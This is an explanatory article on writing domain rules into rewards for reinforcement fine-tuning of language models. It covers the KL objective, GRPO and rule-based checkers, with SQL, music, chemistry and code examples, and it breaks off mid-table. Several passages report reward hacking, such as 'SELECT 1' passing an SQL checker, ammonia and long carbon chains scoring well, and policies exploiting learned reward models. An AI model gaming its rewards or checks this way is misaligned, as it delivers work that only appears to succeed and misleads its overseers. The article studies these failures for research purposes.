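# Writing domain rules into the reward: rule-based rewards and constraints in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

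## What reinforcement fine-tuning optimises, and where a rule can enter

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model. The model answers each training prompt several times, a program or a second model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct answer, which makes the method attractive in fields with explicit rules and few worked examples. A program can often check whether an answer follows a rule that would take an expert hours to illustrate.

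The name "reinforcement fine-tuning" comes from OpenAI, which announced a "Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program" for tasks with a checkable answer in fields such as law, health care and finance. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* dates the programme to December 2024. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, written for the product that followed, describes a cycle of sampling, grading and updating in which the customer supplies the grading. OpenAI is now closing the product. Under the schedule in its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. The technique does not depend on the product, and researchers more often call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answer. The abbreviation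 RFT is ambiguous, because *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2026 version) uses it for a simpler method that trains only on a model's own correct answers.

### One rule, two ways to train

Suppose a company lets its support staff ask questions in plain English, and a language model translates each question into an SQL database query. The company's rule is that every query must run without error and use only the tables open to that employee's role. Support staff may read the tickets and customers tables, for example, but not the salaries table. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tests models on a similar task. The model first decides whether the role allows the question. If it does, the model must write a query that returns the right result and uses only authorised tables, columns and operations.

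Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the rule through examples. Experts write working, permitted queries for a few thousand questions, and training raises the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) in the expert's query, given the question and the tokens before it. Every token in every example has the same weight, which Wang and colleagues write as a coefficient of 1. The procedure doesn't include the rule itself, so the model has to infer it from the fact that no example reads the salaries table, and it is never shown a forbidden query labelled as forbidden.

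Reinforcement learning can start from the same questions without the experts' queries. The model writes several queries for each question. A checker, a deterministic program that scores responses, runs each query and lists the tables it names. It returns 1 if the query runs and names no forbidden table, and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of the queries that scored 1 and lowers that of the rest. Where no program can decide, a grader replaces the checker. The grader is a language model that judges whether a response meets a rule written in words. Reinforcement learning takes more computation than SFT. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025), which trained modestly sized models on SQL this way, notes that a database engine inside the training loop slows training because the model must repeatedly generate and execute queries, while SFT computes its updates directly from the labelled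 examples.

In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The reward r(x,y) is the score given to a response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action as the next token, and the reward as usually arriving once, after the last token. A single reward for the whole response does not identify which token went wrong.

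A model can also earn the reward in the database example without answering the question. The query "SELECT 1" returns the number one, runs on any ordinary database and reads no table, so it scores 1 on every question. The company wants right answers by permitted means, but its score measures only part of that. Such a score is a proxy reward. Training raises the score, and the designers hope that the quality they care about rises with it.

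A better proxy would compare the query's output with the output of an expert's query. *Reward Blindness* (2026) writes this execution reward as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward again requires labels, since somebody has to write the expert's query, and it is still a proxy. A query that omits the restriction to the current year will still match if the test database holds only one year of data. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) found the same kind of gap in several published reward designs, and *Reinforcing Code Generation* also warns of queries that reach the right answer by faulty logic. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had already given the weakness of programmed rewards as one reason to learn rewards from human judgements in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high score in a way that defeats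 the score's purpose.

### The objective and its optimum

If training did nothing except raise the score, the policy could drift anywhere that scores well, "SELECT 1" included. Designers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(policy(y|x)/reference(y|x)). The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model finds unlikely. A coefficient β sets the price, and training maximises

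E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(policy || reference)

where the average runs over prompts from the training set and responses from the policy.

Ziegler and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, an early language model. They used the penalty to keep the responses varied and to keep the policy where the reward is still a valid measure. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because the human judges rated only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

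The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short enough to give in full. It follows Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fix one prompt x. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

maximise E[ r(x,y) − β·log(policy(y|x)/reference(y|x)) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

minimise E[ log(policy(y|x)/reference(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β ]

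Now r/β equals log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

minimise E[ log( policy(y|x) / (reference(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to 1. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible responses. Dividing the denominator by Z(x), and subtracting log Z(x) to compensate, gives

minimise KL( policy || reference·exp(r/β)/Z ) − log Z(x)

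The policy has no influence on log Z(x). The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical. Hence the best policy is

optimum(y|x) = reference(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

For a rule with scores of 1 and 0, training multiplies the odds of a compliant response by exp(1/β) and does nothing else. Suppose the untrained model writes a compliant query 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. With β at 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, and compliance at the optimum rises to 45%. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and compliance exceeds 99.9%. But if the untrained model complies only once in a million attempts, the same factor raises compliance to only about 2%.

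If two compliant queries have the same score, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. For example, if the reference model is three times as likely to produce a clumsy nested query as a clean one, the optimal policy is too. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because Z(x) cancels it. A rule that every response meets, or that none can meet, therefore has no effect on it.

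So a reward reweights what the model can already produce, whereas SFT examples can supply responses that the model would never have written by itself. According to OpenAI's guide, a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve through reinforcement fine-tuning. A language model does give nearly every string some tiny probability, but training can only reinforce responses that turn up in the samples.

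Researchers disagree about how tightly this limit binds in practice. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Reinforcement learning raises pass@1, but in many measurements the untrained model has the higher pass@k when k is large. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives this pattern from the same exponential reweighting, applied to problem-solving strategies that many prompts share. It proves that once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count on two sets of mathematics problems in which only 0 to 1% of the problems were solvable by the trained model but not the untrained one, with up to 1,024 attempts. It also cites a contrary report that prolonged training does enlarge the set of solvable problems. The formula is compatible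 with that report because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so practice on easy questions may well make a first success on a hard one more likely.

Some recent systems drop the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues list among them OLMo 3, an open model with a fully published training process, and Magistral, from the French company Mistral. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on top-scoring responses, and the formula no longer determines how that probability is divided among them. Such a policy stays near its starting point because training moves in small steps and uses only responses the policy has just written.

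### One update, step by step

Nobody can compute the optimum directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Training approaches it by sampling. The most common algorithm for rule-based rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. For each prompt it needs a group of responses and their scores:

1. The policy writes G responses to the same prompt.
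2. The checker gives each response a score.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which yields the response's advantage.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that every token of a response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token of one with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

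A cap limits how much repeated steps on one batch can change a token's probability. The KL penalty, if there is one, is applied separately.

If four queries for one question score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the differences from it are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Each squared difference is 0.25, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the two compliant queries more likely and the other two less likely, by equal amounts. All tokens in a query share its advantage, so when a query fails only because of one forbidden table name, its harmless tokens also become less likely. This partly averages out over many groups, since the harmless tokens also occur in queries that pass.

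If all four queries score 1, or all four score 0, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a group contributes nothing to learning the rule, and at most the KL penalty nudges the policy back towards the reference model. If a model complies 1% of the time and writes eight queries per question, about 92% of the groups contain no compliant query. At a compliance rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of the groups are uniform, meaning that all their queries score the same. OLMo 3 and Magistral filter out uniform groups, and OLMo 3 samples more groups to replace them.

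As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation gives a single success among eight attempts an advantage of about +2.6, compared with +1 for a success in an evenly split group. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Some systems, including OLMo 3, leave out the division. Lambert notes that rare successes on hard questions then count for less, even though they may be the ones worth learning from.

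### Where the rule can enter

So far the rule has been the whole reward. Usually the model must also do a task well, in this example returning the right result, and the designer must decide how to combine the rule with the task. The rule can be a term in the reward, a gate on it, or a constraint with its own limit.

A rule can enter the reward as a weighted term, with its score added to the task's score. In an example from OpenAI's guide about a company's security policy, half the reward depends on whether the model gives the right verdict (yes, no or needs review) and half on a grader's score for the explanation. *Reward Blindness* describes a longer weighted sum for SQL, with terms for the execution match, the choice of tables and columns, the overlap in wording with the expert's query, valid syntax and a language model's judgement.

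A gate gives no reward unless the response satisfies the rule, however well it does otherwise. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* uses a gate that runs each final query on the original database and on two or three altered copies that the model never sees. It gives the reward only if the result matches the expert's on every database.

A constraint leaves the task reward unchanged, counts violations separately and sets a limit on them. For instance, training might maximise the rate of correct results while allowing at most 1% of queries to access a forbidden table. The table below gives the scores for four possible queries. Where the rule is a term in the reward, each part has half the weight.

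| Query | Rule as a term | Rule as a gate | Rule as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result, permitted tables | 1 | 1 | reward 1, no violation |
| Right result, forbidden table | 0.5 | 0 | reward 1, one violation |
| Wrong result, permitted tables | 0.5 | 0 | reward 0, no violation |
| Wrong result, forbidden table | 0 | 0 | reward 0, one violation |

If these four queries form one GRPO group, the term gives advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training neither encourages nor discourages the query that read a forbidden table and got the right result. If the other three queries in the group had all read forbidden tables and got wrong results, it would have an advantage of about +1.7, and training would reinforce the violation. A term therefore lets the policy trade compliance with the rule against success on the task, at a rate set by the weights.

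The gate prevents that trade by giving the four queries advantages of about +1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. But it gives an honest mistake the same reward as a breach of the rule. It also produces many of the all-zero groups early in training, when few queries meet every requirement, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

A constraint limits a rate over many queries, so no single response can meet or break it. The usual way to enforce it is with a multiplier, an adjustable weight on violations that rises while the rate is too high and falls when it is low enough. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β, the weight on the KL penalty, in a similar way. Runs with the same β ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they chose a target distance and adjusted β by at most 2% per step to maintain it.

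None of the three makes a violation impossible. With a KL penalty, any finite reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a positive factor, so a forbidden query that was possible before training remains possible after it. A company that cannot tolerate a single leak from the salaries table has to block forbidden queries when the model is in use, however it trained the model.

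## An early complete example: rules of music and chemistry

Most of these parts existed before anyone applied them to large language models. In *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to write melodies and then corrected it with hand-written rules of composition. This was three years before Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2. They called the method RL Tuner, and renamed it Sequence Tutor in a 2017 version that added an experiment with molecules. The networks are tiny by current standards, so it is fairly easy to see what each rule did.

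### The melody network and its frozen copy

The composer is a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. It learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next symbol, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Each symbol covers a sixteenth of a bar. The 38 possible symbols are three octaves of pitches, plus two symbols for rests and held notes. The trained network correctly predicted 92% of the symbols in its validation data. When it composed by itself, however, 63.3% of its notes fell in passages that repeated one note too often.

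Jaques and colleagues then made copies of the trained network. One became the policy, and another stayed frozen as the reference model. In the notation of the previous section, the objective is

E[r]/c − KL(policy || reference)

where r is the total of the rule scores over a melody. Multiplying the whole expression by c gives E[r] − c·KL, so c is the coefficient β under another name. A large c keeps the melodies close to the songs, and a small c lets the rules dominate. The team reported results for c = 0.5 because those melodies sounded best to them.

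The training algorithm was deep Q-learning, which works differently from GRPO. For each of the 38 possible next symbols, the network estimates the future reward if it plays that symbol and then chooses the best symbols after it. After each step, training moves the estimate for the symbol played towards the reward just received plus half the best estimate for the next step. This discount factor of 0.5 halves the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. Most rules give their reward or penalty at the note that meets or breaks them, so the algorithm does not have to identify which note in a finished melody was at fault.

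The KL penalty favours notes with high probability under the frozen copy, and it also favours variety in the policy's choices. Jaques and colleagues tried three versions, and the plain one, Q, keeps only the first effect. It adds the log of the frozen copy's probability to the rule score, and its best policy always plays the single highest-scoring note. The other two versions, Ψ and G, use the full penalty and sample notes according to learned probabilities.

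### Nine rules and their prices

The rules draw on a textbook of eighteenth-century counterpoint by Robert Gauldin. Magenta's *Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an account that Jaques wrote for Google's music research project, gives them in plain words:

- All notes belong to one key, such as C major.
- The melody starts on the tonic, the key's home note, and so does its last bar.
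- No note sounds more than four times in a row, unless a rest or a held note intervenes.
- The melody moves mostly by small steps, with some larger harmonious intervals. It avoids awkward intervals and jumps of more than an octave.
- After a large leap, the melody eventually comes back, by another leap or gradually. Two leaps in the same direction cost reward.
- The highest note occurs only once, and so does the lowest.
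- The melody does not correlate strongly with itself when shifted by one, two or three beats.
- The melody contains motifs, meaning bars with at least three different notes.
- The melody repeats motifs that it has already used.

A short program can check each of these rules, but some of the programs capture little of the musical idea behind the rule. Musicians use "motif" for a short, recognisable musical thought, but the program accepts any bar with three different notes, even if the notes are random. Jaques and colleagues did not claim that their rules were exhaustive, necessary or even particularly interesting. They relied on the frozen copy for everything about melody that the rules left out.

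Each excessively repeated note brought a penalty of 100 points, while a melody with unique highest and lowest notes earned only 3 points, given at the end. By the formula for the optimal policy, with c = 0.5 and later notes ignored, the penalty divides a note's probability by exp(200), a number with 87 digits, which is in effect a ban. A reward of 3 multiplies the probability by about 400, which makes the note preferred but not required. The discount weakens that preference further, since a reward of 3 at the end of the melody is worth less than 0.0001 one bar earlier, and the melody may well have reached its highest note long before that.

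The team chose these sizes by ear rather than from theory, keeping the values that produced the most pleasant melodies. Their judgment therefore shaped the reward, even though no listener scored melodies during training. *Melodic Line Generation with RNNs, RL and CP* (2022) also describes RL Tuner's penalties as manually tuned. It uses RL Tuner as a framework for combining machine learning with constraint programming, a technique whose solutions always satisfy the stated constraints.

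### What improved and what did not

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each version and measured how often they followed the rules.

| Behaviour | Before tuning | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes excessively repeated | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
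| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |

The rule with the huge penalty nearly eliminated excessive repetition, as its designers had hoped. The share of notes in motifs, which the program defines loosely, rose from 5.9% to about 75% under Q and Ψ. Repeated motifs became about sixteen times as common under Q but still accounted for only about one note in 900.

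The unique highest note became rarer in all three versions, although the reward favoured it. Jaques and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the small reward, and the discount probably contributed. They count playing in key among the successes of Q and Ψ, but both left the key slightly more often than the untuned network, which had almost always stayed in it. A melody that keeps repeating one note has few chances to leave its key, so the more varied melodies may have had more opportunities to go wrong. Compliance with most of the other rules improved under Q and Ψ.

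G is harder to explain. Its melodies had the highest average probability under the frozen copy, and Jaques and colleagues suggest that it traded some compliance with the rules for this higher probability. That trade-off cannot fully explain G's results on the key rule, because the songs also tend to stay in key.

Compliance with the rules was only a proxy for pleasant music, so the team also had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compare randomly chosen pairs of melodies. The workers gave 192 ratings in total. They rated melodies from all three tuned versions significantly higher than the original network's, and they preferred Q and Ψ to G. These ratings are better evidence than the table because the listeners did not judge by the nine rules. But the original network was a weak baseline, given how often it got stuck on one note.

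Another run used the rules alone, without the frozen copy. The average log probability of its notes under the original network fell to −3.65, or a probability of about 1 in 38. The network chooses among 38 symbols, so Jaques and colleagues call this essentially a random policy with respect to the songs. All three versions with the frozen copy stayed closer to the data. The listeners did not hear the rules-only melodies, so the study does not show how much the frozen copy contributed to their enjoyment of the other melodies.

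### Molecules, "N" and chains of carbon

The 2017 version applied the same method to chemistry. SMILES notation represents a molecule as a line of text, with letters for atoms, digits for rings and parentheses for branches. It usually leaves hydrogen atoms implicit, so "N" is ammonia and "CCCCCC" is hexane, an unbranched chain of six carbon atoms. A network can learn to write these strings from examples, and a chemistry program can check whether a string describes a possible molecule and estimate the molecule's properties.

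Two of the properties were logP and drug-likeness. LogP measures, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly a substance prefers an oily solvent to water. Drug-likeness is a score between 0 and 1, known as QED, that combines several physical and chemical properties. Tuning raised the share of valid molecules from 30.3% to 35.8% and the average logP from 2.07 to 4.21. Average drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

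The fall in QED is less surprising given the difference in scale. QED cannot exceed 1, while logP has no such limit. If the reward adds the two with equal weights, the gain of 2.14 in logP counts about eight times as much as the loss of 0.26 in QED. A higher logP is also not always better. Drug designers often want a value within a range, and a reward that simply rises with logP omits the upper limit.

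Jaques and colleagues had to repair the reward before they got these figures. The model had scored well by writing just "N", which is ammonia, a valid and very simple molecule. It had also written long chains of carbon atoms. These scored well because each extra carbon makes a chain oilier, which raises logP, and a row of Cs has no rings or brackets to get wrong. The team added penalties for very short strings and long runs of carbon. Neither exploit had broken an existing rule. Nobody had thought to forbid ammonia because a chemist would never have proposed it as a drug candidate.

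Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the method depended on such hand-written penalties and could still produce unrealistically simple molecules. They ran a cleaner test of the frozen copy's effect, using a deliberately trivial rule that gave a valid molecule 1 if it had no sulphur and −1 if it did, and gave an invalid string 0. They trained one network on the rule alone. They trained another with the log of the frozen copy's probability added to the reward, as in the Q version of the melody experiment. Their own method trained the network to match the frozen copy's distribution reweighted by the exponential of the score, which is the optimum derived in the previous section.

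| | Before tuning | Rule alone | Rule plus log probability | Reweighted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Average molecular weight | 371 | 585 | 232 | 367 |
| Average logP | 3.4 | 11.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

With the rule alone as the reward, the network generated mostly strings of Cs, since carbon chains contain no sulphur. LogP rose to 11.3, although the reward did not include it. Adding the log probability removed the chains but produced small, simple molecules. That reward is highest for a single string, and it favours short strings because each additional character lowers the total log probability. The same effect may have contributed to the "N" result in the earlier work. Only the reweighted distribution satisfied the rule while leaving the molecules otherwise much as they were. Its result also agrees with the formula, which predicts about 99%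 sulphur-free molecules at the setting used.

The comparison also puts the modest gain in validity into perspective. Olivecrona and colleagues started from a network trained on 1.5 million molecules, and 94% of its strings were valid before any reinforcement learning. More thorough pretraining seems to improve validity far more than a reward does for a model that produces valid strings less than a third of the time.

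### What later work on molecules kept

Current language models still use the basic design. Ouyang, Lan and Lin (2026), in *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation*, first fine-tune a language model on molecules, then apply GRPO with scores from a chemistry toolkit and a KL penalty towards a frozen reference. *OLEDLM* (2026), which designs molecules for light-emitting displays, keeps the KL penalty so that the policy does not exploit "holes" in its reward model. *PairIT* (2026) starts from a given molecule and penalizes the policy for moving too far from it. Without that penalty, the policy collapsed to molecules whose properties the prediction model overestimated. On a blood-brain barrier task, the share of outputs that were valid, new and improved fell to 0%.

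The problem with carbon chains has also persisted. Many later projects compared their methods on "penalised logP", which subtracts points from logP for molecules that are hard to synthesise and for rings of more than six atoms. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) notes that no actual discovery effort used this score. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) points out that a very long carbon chain scores extremely well, and most of the models compared in that paper had learned to repeat one pattern many times. Ouyang and colleagues still report the score but concede that maximising it alone may be of limited use.

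Designers still add rules after seeing what a model produces. In *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models* (2025), the policy drifted towards generating radicals, molecules with unpaired electrons, which had good predicted properties but are very unstable in practice, so the team extended its validity check to deal with them. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) built checks into many of their tasks from the outset to test whether a molecule's rings and local groups made it a reasonable candidate for synthesis. Undesirable structures still appeared in some open-ended tasks, so the team removed those answers from the data used to merge its specialist models, and then added a bonus for molecule quality in the last steps of reinforcement learning.

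## Rules written as programs that check the output

The melody network produced only notes, so a program could apply the rules of composition directly to its output. A language model usually surrounds its answer with explanation, and it can write the same answer in many ways. A checker therefore has to find the answer and put it into a standard form before testing it.

### From a response to a number

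Take a maths problem whose correct answer is 1/2, and a response that ends "so the probability is 0.50." A typical checker works in four steps:

1. It extracts the answer, here "0.50." with its full stop.
2. It normalises the answer, for example by removing spaces, the full stop and typesetting commands.
3. It runs the test. The strings "0.50" and "1/2" differ, so a good test converts both to numbers, or uses an algebra program to see whether their difference is zero.
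4. It returns a number, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a finding that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points. Many designers tell the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. Others have a language model extract the answer and a program score it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the extracting model copies "2/3" from the response without seeing the target, and a program then compares it with the target, 4/6. The extracting model cannot award marks, but it can copy the wrong thing. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) similarly uses a language model to convert travel plans from prose into JSON, a structured data format, and programs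 to check the entries.

For other kinds of output, mainly the third step changes. A compiler checks whether a program is grammatical, and unit tests run it on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A database engine executes a query. A solver tests whether an answer satisfies a set of equations or logical conditions. A plan validator replays a plan action by action. In BlocksWorld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, a validator can track where every block is. When the plan picks up the red block, the validator checks that nothing is on top of it, then updates the block's position. The plan passes if it contains no illegal move and ends in the goal arrangement.

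These checks need different amounts of expert work. Answer matching needs a correct answer to every problem, and unit tests need the expected outputs. A plan validator needs only the rules and the goal, so it can accept a valid plan that no expert had thought of.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

The best-known design comes from DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. For maths, the model had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases checked the code. The format reward required the model to enclose its reasoning in a pair of tags, but no rule governed what the reasoning contained.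 During training, R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken more computation and complicated the process. It did use learned reward models to train the later model R1 on general requests with no checkable answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training with these reward models risked reward hacking.

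R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which no rule discouraged. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models relied on checkable rewards by October 2026. Developers also use these rewards to train agents, meaning models that act through software tools. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training tool use this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, whose policy generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 processors. Reflection runs tests in a separate environment, and a language model then reviews the submissions that pass, whereas in R1-Zero the checkers' verdict was final.

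DeepSeek's two equal parts leave open how much each smaller rule should be worth. *SRPO* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, sets out a full list of prices:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Maths answer fully correct | 1 |
| Maths answer partly correct | 0.2 |
| Program passes every test | 1 |
| Wrong maths answer, or any failed test | 0 |
| Answer in the required format | 0.2 |
| Response mixes languages | −0.1 |

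An answer is partly correct if, for example, it gives only one of the right options in a multiple-choice question. The total is the sum of the points that apply. A well-formatted answer in one language earns 1.2 if it is correct and 0.2 if it is wrong. A correct answer with bad formatting and mixed languages would still earn 0.9 if the checker could find it, while an answer that is not fully correct can earn at most 0.4. Equal weights do not keep correct answers ahead in this way, because they produce the same kind of tie as in the database example.

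Even a small reward for format can have a large effect in GRPO. Suppose that every response to a hard question is wrong, but half of them have the right format and score 0.2, while the rest score 0. GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the responses had been right and half wrong. The model therefore learns the format from questions it cannot yet solve, and the small size of the reward does not weaken the effect.

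Kuaishou's model scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek's method scored 47.0% with the same base model and about ten times as many training steps. Kuaishou also trained the model on maths before programming and dropped questions that it always got right, so the comparison does not show whether the reward values assigned to the rules made a difference.

### Scoring a query by its results

Text-to-SQL rewards usually combine format rules with a test that executes the query. Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025), in *Think2SQL*, set the reward to

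0.85·(SQL score) + 0.10·(format) + 0.05·(tags)

The format score is 1 if the response contains its reasoning and then a query, each inside the right pair of tags. The tag score gives 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once. One version of the SQL score is the yes/no comparison with the result of the expert's query, and the other averages three measures of how closely the two results agree.

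In their example, the model's query returns an unwanted column of surnames and omits a filter. Half of its columns are right (0.5), it includes every required column (1), and the ratio of row counts is 0.4. These scores average 0.63, which gives a total reward of about 0.69 if the tags are in order. The yes/no version would give 0.15.

Papicchio and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with the averaged score and tested them on the 1,530 development questions of BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 50.0% for the model with 3 billion parameters, from 47.6% to 56.1% with 7 billion, and from 54.1% to 60.2% with 14 billion. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 54.1%. However, the reward required an expert's query for each of about 9,000 training questions, and the prompts listed only the relevant tables, so the models did not have to find them in a large database.

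### Putting the penalty on the faulty token

Each of these rewards assigns one number to a whole response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls this an outcome-level reward. A step-level reward is given at the end of each reasoning step, and a token-level reward can differ from one token to the next.

Many checkers produce enough information for a token-level reward. A compiler, for example, reports the line on which it found an error. In *RLSF* (reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback; Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024), a tool analyses the response and produces such a report, called a certificate, which a reward function converts into one number per token. The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which usually takes its baseline from a second network that predicts future reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's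 mean score.

One task is to translate pseudo-code, a plain-English description of a program, into C++. Tokens on a line with a compiler error receive 0. All other tokens receive 1 + r, where r is the share of tests the program passes, or 0 if it does not compile. If a ten-line program has an error on line 4, the tokens on that line receive 0 and the rest receive 1. If the program compiles and passes 60% of its tests, every token receives 1.6. Compiler errors can be traced to specific lines, but a failed test lowers the reward of every token equally.

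The results for Google's CodeGemma-2b were:

| Training | Programs that compile | Tests passed, on average | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.3% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| SFT, then a yes/no reward | 54.9% | 24.7% | 12.8% |
| SFT, then RLSF | 64.0% | 41.3% | 28.8% |

Jha and colleagues report a gain of 31.43% in functional correctness over SFT, meaning that the average share of tests passed rose by 31.43 percentage points, from 9.87% to 41.30%. The share of fully correct programs rose less, by about 20 points. RLSF was applied after SFT, so the gain measures the benefit of further training and does not show that RLSF could replace the SFT examples. Before SFT, none of the model's programs compiled. Two other models gained about 8 and 24 points in tests passed.

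The table does not isolate the value of locating errors either, because the yes/no reward checked only whether the program compiled, whereas RLSF also rewarded passing tests. A compile-only reward may do little to make programs correct. With that reward, the share of compiling programs from another model, stable-code-instruct-3b, rose from 12.0% to 48.4%, but the share of tests passed rose only from 10.8% to 10.9%.

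The comparison is fairer in the chemistry experiments, where both rewards drew on the same specifications. The models had to write a molecule from a description, predict the product of a reaction, or work back from a product to its ingredients. A chemistry toolkit located faults such as unclosed rings. If a predicted product contained atoms that were absent from the ingredients, the reward penalized those atoms. Faults with no location, such as a missing functional group (a characteristic cluster of atoms), lowered the reward for the whole answer.

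| Exact matches, Mistral-7B | SFT | Then yes/no reward | Then RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule from description | 1.1% | 4.0% | 13.6% |
| Product of a reaction | 7.2% | 10.4% | 21.3% |
| Ingredients of a product | 23.3% | 28.5% | 32.1% |

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Llama-2-7B solved 1% of the test games before training and still solved 1% after training with a yes/no reward. Such a reward gives a model little to learn from when it succeeds so rarely. After training with token-level feedback from an algebra program, Llama-2-7B solved 26%.

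*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) combines several tools to compute the reward. A parser flags tokens that break Python's grammar. A linter, which inspects code without running it, looks for common logical mistakes and security weaknesses. Unit tests or a robot simulator supply the rest of the reward, depending on the task. When a tool can locate a fault, the method penalizes the tokens responsible. It spreads the reward from unit tests evenly over the code.

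The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with PPO. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, its success rate rose from 46.0% to 65.3%, and on a version with stricter tests from 41.3% to 55.6%. On 80 robot tasks, the results changed as follows:

| Outcome | Before | After |
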